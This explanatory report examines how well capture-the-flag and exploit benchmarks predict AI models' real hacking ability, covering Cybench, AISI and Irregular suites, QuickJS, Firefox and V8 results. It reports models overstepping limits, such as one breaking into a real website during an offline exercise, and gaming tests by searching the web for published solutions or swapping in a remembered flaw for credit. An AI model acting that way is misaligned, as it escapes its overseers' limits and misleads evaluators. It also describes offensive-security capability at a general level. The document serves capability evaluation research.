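where *M* is the moral payoff, *W* is the effect on the person's wealth, *v* is the amount at stake, *n* is the strength of the social norm and *s* is the degree of scrutiny. Scrutiny appears only in the moral term. An experimenter who watches the players therefore makes selfishness more costly without changing the money, and the model predicts more generosity in the laboratory than in an unobserved setting. Higher stakes should usually push the other way.

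One experiment suggests that people give more when researchers can scrutinize their choices. The share of players who gave away at least $3 of $10 fell from 46% to 16% when the researchers could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List acknowledge that other teams' data cast doubt on this result. The evidence on stakes is also mixed. In one study, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20% of the money, but another found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40.

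List had also compared the same kind of people in both settings. He brought experienced sports-card dealers into a laboratory, where buyers who offered more money received better cards, although the dealers had no obligation to supply them. He then sent buyers to a card show to make similar offers to dealers unaware of the experiment. When the dealers thought a buyer could not have the card professionally graded, or was unlikely to return, the price offered had little relationship to the card's quality. Self-selection may have added to the gap between the laboratory and the show. Dealers who had declined the laboratory invitation were less generous at the show than those who had accepted, but the samples were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

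*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) summarizes a reply to Levitt and List by the economist Colin Camerer. Camerer argued that the features Levitt and List listed matter less than they suggested, and that experimenters can change most of them to match a particular setting. He saw no evidence that experiments designed this way fail to carry over to the setting they match. He also distinguished a policy view, in which an experiment should forecast what will happen somewhere specific, from a science view, in which it should reveal general principles. On the science view, he considered it irrelevant whether a result carries over to the field.

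Camerer also reanalyzed the card-dealer data. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), who disagree with him, describe the reanalysis in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*. Camerer concentrated on the part of the data he thought matched the laboratory most closely and applied different statistical tests, and some results went from significant to marginally significant. Al-Ubaydli and List reply that he discarded hundreds of observations and chose tests that economists rarely use. They add that before anyone announced a grading service at the show, neither local nor visiting dealers rewarded higher offers.

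Both sides accept that dealers supplied much lower quality at the show than in the laboratory for the same prices. They disagree about how price affected quality. A study of charitable giving in Zurich also found that the amounts people gave in the laboratory did not match what they gave outside it. Students' gifts in the laboratory correlated with their real gifts to two university funds, but students who had never given to the funds before still gave away 75% of their laboratory money.

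Kessler and Vesterlund think that most of this argument is about the wrong question, because most laboratory experimenters want to know the direction of an effect. They use a framework from the economists Armin Falk and James Heckman, in which an outcome depends on all its causes:

*Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ)

An experimenter varies one cause, *X*₁, of an outcome *Y* and holds the other causes fixed. The size of the effect carries over to settings where the causes have different values only if *X*₁ affects *Y* linearly and its effect doesn't depend on the other causes. The direction carries over under weaker conditions, namely that *Y* always moves the same way as *X*₁ increases and that the other causes don't reverse the relationship. For example, a debugger might help a model attack both small and large programs, but help much more with the small ones.

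That answer is less comforting to a developer deciding whether to release a model. The developer wants to know whether the model can break into well-defended companies, and can't tell this just from knowing that it does better with a debugger than without one.

### Experiments that show what can happen

*In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, contains an earlier version of Camerer's science view. Mook argues that critics often fault experiments for failing to do something the experimenters never intended. An experimenter may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can happen even if it rarely does. Artificial conditions can even strengthen a finding, because people have more reason to expect an effect elsewhere if it appears in a setting that should suppress it.

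Mook's argument covers some demonstrations of dangerous capability. For instance, one successful attack on a hardened browser refutes the claim that no AI model can carry one out. But the argument applies only to what the experiment demonstrated. If a model extracts a flag from a small password program, whether it could also attack a hardened browser is an ordinary question of external validity. Similarly, a model that takes over an undefended range after starting inside it has shown only that it can take over that range. The result matters for real companies if some of them have equally weak defenses and an attacker can get inside. Showing that such companies exist is easier than estimating the model's success against an average company, but it still requires evidence from outside the test.

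Most toy targets also lack the kind of artificiality that strengthens a finding, because testers usually make the task easier than it would be in the field. Irregular's accident, in which a model broke into a real website during what should have been an offline exercise, happened in the field, so no inference from the laboratory is needed. But one incident doesn't give a success rate. Mook's defense no longer applies once a government asks how often such attacks would succeed or how much damage they would do.

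### When changing the stand-in makes the outcome worse

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for the outcome that patients care about, because the outcome itself takes too long to observe. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, hoping to prevent deaths.

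The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that hope. The investigators first checked that the drugs suppressed each patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patients who responded to either a drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs more than doubled the risk of death in patients whose surrogate had improved.

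Irregular beats did predict death among patients in general, but it was a mistake to infer that any drug that reduced them would also reduce deaths. The drugs also provoked fatal heart rhythms in some patients, an effect that the count of irregular beats did not capture.

The statistician Ross Prentice stated what a valid surrogate would require in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. The surrogate must be informative about the outcome, and it must also satisfy

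*P*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *P*(*T* | *S*)

In words, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not change the predicted outcome. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must be reflected in the surrogate. This condition is demanding, and a correlation between *S* and *T* cannot establish it. Researchers need trials that measure both the surrogate and the outcome, and a surrogate that works for one kind of drug may fail for another.

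Test scores become surrogates when developers use them to judge a safety measure. Suppose a developer modifies a model to make it less useful to hackers, and its CTF score falls from 76% to 40%, the same as an older model's. Under Prentice's condition, the score is a valid surrogate only if the two models are equally successful against real targets. If the modification only made the model worse at puzzle-like tasks, it could be far more dangerous than the older one. Even if the score had ranked unmodified models well for years, it could fail here, as the heartbeat count did when doctors began to change it with drugs.

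### Tests that use a piece of the job

Employers have a better record, partly because they can observe the outcome they want to predict. In a work-sample test, an applicant does part of the job, such as repairing an engine or writing a short program. Researchers then correlate the scores with later job performance, usually measured by supervisors' ratings. An influential 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put this correlation at 0.54, the highest for any selection method they compared.

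Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) revised the figure to 0.33 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Their main concern was range restriction. An employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires, whose test scores may vary less than those of all applicants, and this lowers the correlation. Researchers therefore adjust it upward. If *r* is the correlation among the people hired, and *k* is how many times more widely scores vary among applicants, a standard correction is

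*r*′ = *kr* / √(1 + *r*²(*k*² − 1))

With *r* = 0.33 and *k* = 1.5, the corrected value is 0.46. With *k* = 1, it stays at 0.33. Sackett and colleagues concluded that researchers had often assumed too large a *k*, and recommended correcting only with good information about *k*. In their analysis, the estimate for general cognitive ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, had the highest estimate, at 0.42. The new figure for work samples also reflects more recent studies.

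A correlation of 0.33 is useful to an employer who hires many people. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 61% of the applicants in the top half on the test would also be in the top half on the job, compared with 50% if the employer chose at random. The correlation is much less useful for judging one applicant, which is closer to the situation of a developer deciding whether to release a model. Hacking tests might still be better predictors than work samples, because AI models vary more in ability than applicants for the same job, and supervisors' ratings are a noisy measure of job performance.

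The revision was also large. Psychologists had decades of data on both tests and jobs, but their best estimate fell by more than a third when they revisited the data and their assumptions.

### Which features make transfer more likely

Laboratory claims about the direction of an effect hold up better in the field than claims about size or level. Kessler and Vesterlund found little or no disagreement on this between the two sides of the debate in economics. But the reversals Mitchell found show that even direction is uncertain when the laboratory effect is small, so testers can be more confident in a large difference between two models than in a small one.

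Giving people a realistic task can matter more than testing them in a realistic setting. Al-Ubaydli and List describe a study by Stoop and colleagues (2012), who adapted a standard cooperation game for recreational fishermen. Laboratory players usually cooperate in this game, but the fishermen hardly did. The researchers then changed one feature at a time and found that the gap came from the nature of the task rather than from the participants or the laboratory, although in theory the two versions posed the same problem. When they ran the game in the same way in both places, they got nearly the same result. For a hacking test, this suggests that moving a puzzle onto a company's real servers would add less realism than changing the model's task to resemble a real attack.

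Results are also more trustworthy when they hold up across different test designs. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) cites an experiment that randomly assigned thousands of people to different research teams' designs for testing whether competition affects moral behavior. The true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. A second analysis, covering 86 studies, found that differences in design and statistical method mattered more than differences between populations, and that accounting for all three roughly doubled the standard errors. If AI tests behave like these experiments, a testing team that reports only the sampling error from one test suite is probably overconfident by a similar margin.

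Finally, a field that regularly checks its laboratory results against the outside world may learn to produce results that hold up better there. Mitchell suggests that this partly explains the strong record of industrial-organizational psychology, whose researchers have traditionally distrusted laboratory studies and so have had to answer doubts about external validity. Mitchell doubts that their topics are simply easier to study in a laboratory, since social psychologists also study behavior in complex social settings.

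## What do capture-the-flag scores measure, and do they track harder tests?

Cybench, the Stanford collection of 40 contest puzzles, came out in August 2024, and many AI companies adopted it. The best model at the time solved 17.5% of the puzzles. By early 2026 the strongest models solved every puzzle Anthropic ran, so Cybench can no longer show which of them is better at hacking.

### How Cybench works

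*Cybench* took 17 tasks from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert, all from contests held between 2022 and 2024. In an HKCert task called MOTP, for "multiple one-time password", the model faces a website that asks for a username, a password and several one-time codes. It gets a copy of the site's source code, with a dummy flag in place of the real one. One file shows that the username and password are both "admin". Another checks the codes with a loose comparison that treats the logical value *true* as equal to almost any text. A model that sends *true* instead of the codes passes the check and can retrieve the real flag from the server.

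A model's score is the share of tasks for which it finds the flag. The researchers measured each task's difficulty by its first solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the original contest. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024 they gave eight models one attempt at each task, with at most 15 rounds of commands. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks, seven of the 40. Without hints, no model solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes.

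To give credit for partial progress, *Cybench* also breaks the tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. The leading model depended on the scoring rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks without these questions as a guide (17.5%), GPT-4o found the most flags with them (also 17.5%), and OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share of the questions themselves (46.8%). The differences were also small. Without the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved two more tasks than GPT-4o, which scored 12.5%.

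*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints in the same way for ten other challenges. In early trials, no model captured a final flag, so they would all have scored zero under ordinary scoring. With credit for steps such as finding a password or getting a first foothold on the machine, the best model averaged 35%. The study excluded models above a price limit, so the result does not show what the strongest models could do.

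### Skills inside and outside the puzzle

Cybench tests five skills: breaking encryption, attacking websites, taking programs apart to see how they work, recovering hidden information from files, and exploiting flaws in running programs. It also has a miscellaneous category. The Cybench paper acknowledges that a challenge typically demonstrates only one skill, but argues that carefully chosen challenges can still be good proxies for real hacking.

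Besides stealth, CTF challenges don't test choosing a target or keeping access after a restart, because the player is given the target's address and the exercise ends when the player finds the flag. Most also involve a single vulnerable service, so the player doesn't have to work out which other machines a stolen password will open.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each of ten independent steps. It would score 90% on a suite that tested the steps separately. If one failure ends the attack, the model completes the whole sequence only 35% of the time (0.9^10). If it can notice each failure and try once more, it succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99^10). Separate puzzles barely test this ability to recover, which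 accounts for the whole difference between 35% and 90%.

Human contests also have a format in which each team attacks the others' services while repairing its own. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found that 2025 models answered about 70% of security knowledge questions correctly but succeeded only 20 to 40% of the time in these attack-and-defence contests. Because this compares written questions with practical work, it doesn't isolate the effect of having an opponent. It does show that a model can know a good deal about security without being able to apply it reliably in a live contest.

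### Scores at four levels of difficulty

AISI sorts its narrow hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 96-task suite and a 70-task version for comparisons with older models. The 70-task version has 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices (one to three years of experience), 19 for practitioners (three to ten years) and 8 for experts (ten years or more).

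Success on the apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to Digit.fyi. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

That 73% is an average over tasks and over five attempts at each. It could mean that the model always solves about three-quarters of the tasks, or that it solves every task about three times in four. An attacker who can retry would do better in the second case. The 70-task version also has only eight expert tasks, so each one is worth 12.5 percentage points of the expert score.

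Cybench scores rose just as steeply. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports an increase from 10% for models of early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, mostly in the second half of 2025. Anthropic later ran 35 of the 40 tasks on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Both models solved all 35 on the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, and Anthropic stopped considering the benchmark informative about its strongest models. Some of the rise since 2024 may come from better tools and larger budgets, because later testers did not keep to the original limit of 15 rounds of commands.

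### Contamination by published solutions

After a contest, players often publish write-ups of how they solved each challenge. If a write-up enters a model's training data, the model may reproduce the solution instead of working it out. An early test on another CTF collection suggests this effect can be large. A version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals of a university contest but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 puzzles may also have been harder, so training on write-ups may not explain the whole drop.

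Cybench used recent puzzles to try to avoid this problem. Nearly half came out after December 2023, the training data cutoff for most of the tested models. This protection was temporary, since developers could train later models on the puzzles and their write-ups.

Models can also find answers during the test. Peters (2025), who ran several CTF collections as a personal research project, repeatedly caught models searching the web for write-ups until he restricted their network access. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private set of test questions deals with only one. It adds that nobody can certify a benchmark as free of contamination during a run, because that depends on how each tester sets up the run.

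Contamination doesn't explain all of the progress. Irregular keeps its narrow tasks private and designs them to avoid overlap with public puzzles. The leading models scored near zero on the hard private tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn, and public scores rose in the same months. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data and tools.

If a model remembers a write-up of a challenge, its score overstates its ability to discover zero-days. But many real attackers exploit published flaws in software that the victim has not updated. Knowledge of old exploits is part of the ability to carry out those attacks, though remembering the flag itself never is.

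### Two models on three suites

Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on three suites of increasing realism, which allows a direct comparison between narrow tasks and harder ones. The most basic suite has 22 self-contained tasks on simulated network attacks, finding and exploiting flaws, and avoiding detection.

The next suite has ten long scenarios that Irregular built from studies of real incidents. The model has to plan an attack over many stages in a simulated organization. The organizations have monitoring tools and sometimes simulated employees the model can try to deceive. In one variation, the model has to extract login details from a recorded meeting.

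The most realistic suite, described in Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, uses actual phones, databases, browsers and other products. The testers don't plant flaws or suggest a route. They set the model's starting position and its goal, such as reading a protected file, and hide a flag that the model can see only if it achieves the goal. Some challenges use an old version of a product with a known flaw, so success does not always mean that the model discovered a new one.

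Irregular reports these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Narrow tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Narrow tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems: all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| Real systems: Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems: Medium | 15% | 30% |
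| Real systems: Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems: Elite | 0% | 0% |

On real systems, the new model solved two and a half times as many challenges and found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Its successful runs also cost substantially less at the same price per token. The average score across the three kinds of narrow task, weighted equally, rose from 77% to 84%, which on its own might suggest that the new model was only slightly better.

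Saturation can explain much of this difference. Exam designers often describe the chance *P* that a person answers a question correctly as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *β*)))

where *θ* is the person's ability, *β* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the chance rises with ability. The curve is S-shaped, so a given gain in ability changes *P* most when *P* is near 50% and very little when it is near 0 or 100%.

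If we set *a* to 1 and, for simplicity, treat all the tasks in each group as equally difficult, the rise from 27% to 59% on the scenarios corresponds to a gain in *θ* of about 1.4. The same gain would raise a score of 94% to only about 98%, and a score of 85% to about 96%. The small improvements on simulated network attacks and on exploiting flaws are therefore consistent with a large increase in ability. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), an analysis of how benchmarks lose their value, similarly concludes that as models improve and answers leak, most of the useful information from a whole suite comes from the few tasks that are still difficult and that models have not seen.

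The same calculation predicts too high a score for evasion. A gain of 1.4 would have raised that score from 51% to about 80%, but it rose to only 52%. The score was still far below its maximum, so the model seems to have improved at breaking in without improving at staying hidden. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 narrow tasks at least once. It averaged 100% on the other two kinds of task, so the two it never solved must have involved evasion. With so few tasks, the flat score is only tentative evidence, but it is a reason not to summarize hacking ability in a single number. A company that relies on detecting intruders would want to see the evasion score separately.

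The older GPT-5.2-Codex fits the same pattern. It scored 80% on Irregular's narrow exploitation tasks but solved none of the long scenarios, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85% on the exploitation tasks and 27% on the scenarios. If Irregular kept the tasks roughly the same, a gain of five points on the exploitation tasks came with a gain of 27 points on the scenarios.

In all of these comparisons, the narrow tasks ranked the models in the same order as the harder tests but were a poor guide to the size of the gaps between models. Three models from one developer are too few to estimate a correlation. The suites also differ in both difficulty and realism, so the results don't show that the puzzle format itself is uninformative. Much harder puzzles might have separated the two newer models as clearly as the real systems did.

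Neither model solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed did not extend to fully hardened targets. The small number of Elite challenges also limits that conclusion. If the percentages are the shares of challenges solved, fewer than 30 of the 226 were Elite. A model that failed all of 25 randomly chosen targets, for example, could still have a true success rate of up to about 11% (at 95% confidence).

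### Measuring tasks in human working time

When a test suite becomes too easy, testers need a way to compare its scores with those on its replacement. One approach is to rate every task in both suites by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. The research organization METR developed this method for software engineering, and Peters applied it to hacking.

Peters replaced the difficulty *β* in the equation above with the human working time, counted in doublings. He then fitted a curve for each model and read off its time horizon, the task length that the model completes with a chosen probability. For example, if a model completes one-hour tasks half the time, its 50% horizon is one hour. If *a* is 0.69 per doubling, its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, because the equation gives a probability of 0.8 for tasks two doublings shorter than one hour.

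The tasks came from five collections and ranged from half a second to 25 hours of human time. Peters found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every five months and stood at about six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. METR's horizon for software engineering was about an hour. Part of that gap may come from how the human times were obtained. Only Cybench had recorded times, and Peters, a software engineer rather than a security specialist, estimated most of the others with the help of AI. Cybench's times also come from the fastest of many teams, whose members may have worked in parallel. A single expert would usually need longer, so a horizon based on contest times will look too short.

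AISI improved on this by timing experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and asking experts to estimate the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The revision roughly doubles the one-year forecast, since a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

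Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and the method began to fail. Calculating a horizon requires tasks long enough for the model to start failing. AISI's suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of which would take 12, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI keeps some failures in the data by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, although it allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks. The limit makes models from different years comparable, but the results understate what the newer ones can do.

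The scale also assumes that tasks that take people equally long are equally difficult for a model. This looked reasonable in 2024, when at least one model solved 73% of the Cybench tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, and none solved a longer one without help. But the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a programming model from Meta, found that some models solved a larger share of Cybench's hard tasks than of its medium ones.

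Such exceptions are unsurprising, because people and models are slow at different things. A model can read thousands of lines of code in the time a person needs for a page. At Insomni'hack, a Swiss contest, the top team used AI to solve 27 of the 30 challenges. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the remaining three. One was a video game that somebody had to play by hand on a physical console, and the other required players to deceive the organizers in person. Neither obstacle has much to do with how many hours a person would need.

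Irregular predicts difficulty from features of the target rather than from the time humans take. These features include how closely other researchers have already examined the code and which protections surround it. Its predictions for real systems were only partly successful. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular expects such errors for individual challenges and recommends looking at results across the whole suite.

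Even a perfect scale for puzzles would not show the length of the real attacks a model can carry out. AISI says its time horizons apply only to tasks that resemble those in its suite. An expert might need 12 hours to break a difficult piece of encryption or to search a company's network for something worth stealing, and a model that can do the first may not be able to do the second.

### Are CTF scores still worth having?

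David Slater of Armadin told Axios that by the end of 2025 his company considered public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Its AI agents had overtaken all of them within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. Slater wants tests that involve longer attacks in environments resembling working systems and that measure the effort and cost of an attack. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but GPT-6 Astra's results support much of it. AISI, which runs CTF challenges itself, expects that tests without defences will no longer distinguish between the most capable models.

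The scores themselves are also doubtful, by Gulliksen's argument about coaching, if those four weeks of training made the agents no better against real systems. Macaulay and colleagues see a similar problem in human contests, where a captured flag used to be good evidence that the player understood the security flaw but may now show only that the player had access to a capable model.

Irregular designed its real-systems suite because older tests had become too easy, yet it still calls controlled benchmarks essential. Evaluators can use them to confirm that a model has reached a certain level, check whether a new version has lost an ability, and compare weaker models. Because the puzzles stay the same, scores can be compared across years, provided the answers have not leaked. Real products change as manufacturers repair flaws, so Irregular warns against comparing one model's June result with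 another's September result, even on the same version of its real-systems suite.

AISI's study of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shows that narrow tasks can still distinguish between models below the frontier. On these tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. But on AISI's simulated networks, it only matched the older Claude Opus 4.5, which put it almost seven months behind. AISI treats the larger gap as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep following a long plan.

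## Does breaking a small program predict breaking a large, hardened one?

QuickJS is a small program that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan used it to test how well AI models could turn a software flaw into a working exploit. QuickJS is real software, but it is far smaller than the programs that run JavaScript inside Chrome and Firefox. Over the next eight months, Anthropic, OpenAI and university researchers tested newer models on those larger programs, and their results show how much the QuickJS experiment predicted.

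### The QuickJS experiment

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) compared two agents, AI models with tools that let them work through a long task on their own. One ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both attacked the same zero-day in QuickJS, which another of Heelan's agents had discovered, so they could not have memorized a published exploit for it. According to Starlog, a site that describes Heelan's code, the agents received a bug report and an input that triggered the flaw, so the experiment tested whether they could write exploits, not whether they could find flaws.

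Heelan set six scenarios with different protections, restrictions and goals. In some, the agent could not rely on fixed memory locations or know how the program's memory was arranged at the start. The goals included opening a command shell, writing a file and connecting back to an attacker's server. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens each, and 30 million tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

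A program checked the results. In one check, it waited for a network connection from the computer running QuickJS. QuickJS had no normal way to make such a connection, so receiving one proved that the exploit had worked.

The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in less than an hour each. In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write specified text to a specified file, although Heelan had removed QuickJS's own functions for handling files. He had also turned on several modern mitigations, including unpredictable memory locations and a sandbox that blocked command shells. GPT-5.2 succeeded by chaining together seven calls to functions already in memory. The successful run took just over three hours, used 50 million tokens and cost about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost closer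 to $150.

Heelan noted that the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox have about ten times as much code as QuickJS and are at least ten times as complex. He thought models could probably exploit them "either now or in the near future", but said nobody could be sure without trying. He also noted that the agents got past the mitigations by using known gaps in them, as human exploit writers usually do. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can defeat a protection with no known gap.

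### When Heelan expects success to carry over

Heelan's main conclusion extends beyond QuickJS. He predicts that some kinds of hacking task will become "industrialised", meaning that an organization's results will depend on how many tokens it can buy rather than how many hackers it employs. He gives two requirements. An agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, which takes suitable tools and a model good enough to make sensible decisions. It must also have a fast, accurate and automatic way to check whether a solution works.

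Exploit writing meets both requirements, because an attacker can install a copy of the target, fail in private and use only the exploit that works. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts will produce at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). But if the model has no chance against a target, more attempts won't help. Another essay, *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, describes exploit writing as a search that an agent can continue indefinitely and whose results are easy to test.

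Heelan is less certain about tasks in which a wrong move ends the attempt, and says his experiment provides less information about them. An intruder moving through a company's network or stealing its data can't work out the whole attack in advance, and one mistake may alert the defenders. Heelan suggests that an early sign of progress would be companies selling agents that run production computer systems without human help, because those agents also have to avoid irreversible mistakes, such as deleting a customer's database.

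He also asks AI developers and government institutes to change their tests. In his view, CTF challenges, synthetic targets and old flaws reveal little about whether a model can find and exploit zero-days in well-defended software. He wants testers to use a very large number of tokens attacking targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, then publish the number of tokens used and exploits produced. Even finding no exploits would be useful, because readers would know how hard the testers had tried.

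### Firefox without its outer defenses

Anthropic was already working with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Opus 4.6, the successor to one of Heelan's models, found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. They then asked the model to write exploits that used these flaws to read and write a file on the target computer. It succeeded twice in several hundred runs costing about $4,000.

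A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported results on the same test for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which wrote working exploits 181 times. In another 29 attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, an important step towards running an attacker's code, but did not finish the exploit. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, lists 250 trials, so the success rate was about 72%.

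Both tests used Firefox's JavaScript engine in an artificial setup without the browser's outer defenses, including its process sandbox, which confines the part of the browser that displays web pages. Ben Asher and colleagues call Opus 4.6's two exploits "crude" for this reason and say Firefox's full defenses would have stopped them.

The 181 successes also involved few bugs. The test started from 50 categories of crash, but the summary of Anthropic's results reports that Mythos Preview used only four bugs and Opus 4.6 only one. According to the newsletter kenhuangus, Mythos Preview settled on the same two bugs in nearly every trial, even when it started from a different crash. This is good evidence that the model can reliably exploit a few Firefox bugs, but it doesn't show what share of Firefox bugs it can exploit. An attacker may need only one, though, and choosing the most useful bug is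 part of the skill.

Results on QuickJS poorly predicted how existing models would do against Firefox. Opus 4.5 solved four of the six QuickJS scenarios with mitigations switched on. Its successor succeeded only twice against Firefox's engine, in about 1% of attempts or fewer, even without the outer defenses. Those successes cost about $2,000 each, compared with a limit of about $30 per run for Opus 4.5 on QuickJS. But Heelan's prediction also covered the near future, and within three months a newer model was routinely exploiting Firefox's engine.

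### Chrome's engine with its own protections on

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it, but no example exploit. This is roughly the information an attacker has soon after a patch comes out.

Lee and Brumley left V8's normal protections on, including the heap sandbox, which tries to confine an attacker to a region of memory that belongs to the engine. The heap sandbox is separate from the process sandbox, which Anthropic left out of its Firefox tests. ExploitBench also leaves out the process sandbox, because it runs V8 without the rest of the browser.

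The benchmark awards up to 16 flags for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Each model had three attempts per flaw, of up to 300 turns each. The table shows May 2026 results for some of the models, giving the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the heap sandbox | Got outside the heap sandbox | Ran its own code |
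|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the test had measured only whether models could trigger the flaw, GPT-5.5 would have looked about three-quarters as capable as Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 never ran its own code in this setup, though it did on one flaw when using OpenAI's programming tool. The weaker models often stalled well before the turn limit, so more turns might not have helped them much. Mythos Preview's attempts cost an average of $204 each.

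Experts also misjudged what was possible. In one case, Mythos Preview completed an attack using a method that Lee and the original exploit's author had privately rejected as too complex to work reliably.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI allowed five attempts per flaw and gave full credit if any attempt ran the attacker's code. Otherwise, the model received the share of the 16 flags it had earned. Astra therefore fully succeeded at least once in each of the 41 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's score includes partial credit, so 78.5% is not the share of tasks in which it ran the attacker's code.

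### Why the score fell to 39% on recent flaws

OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen material about the old flaws during training, so it rebuilt the benchmark with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39% on these, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Memorized material, harder flaws or changes in the test's conditions could each explain the fall from 100%.

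**Memorized material may inflate scores.** In one of the original tasks, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but it recalled a different published flaw in V8, used that to run its own code, and received full credit. OpenAI cites this as a reason to think the 100% score may be inflated. Similarly, Anthropic saw Mythos Preview refer to published walkthroughs for a few known Linux flaws. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days partly to avoid this problem.

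Lee and Brumley's grading gives some protection against copying. It changes memory locations between rounds, which caused 429 submissions with fixed addresses to fail. It can't detect when a model has adapted a remembered method to the new locations. Lee and Brumley mostly saw models recalling general techniques, as human experts do, rather than reproducing whole exploits. Recalling techniques doesn't make a score misleading about new flaws if the same techniques work on them.

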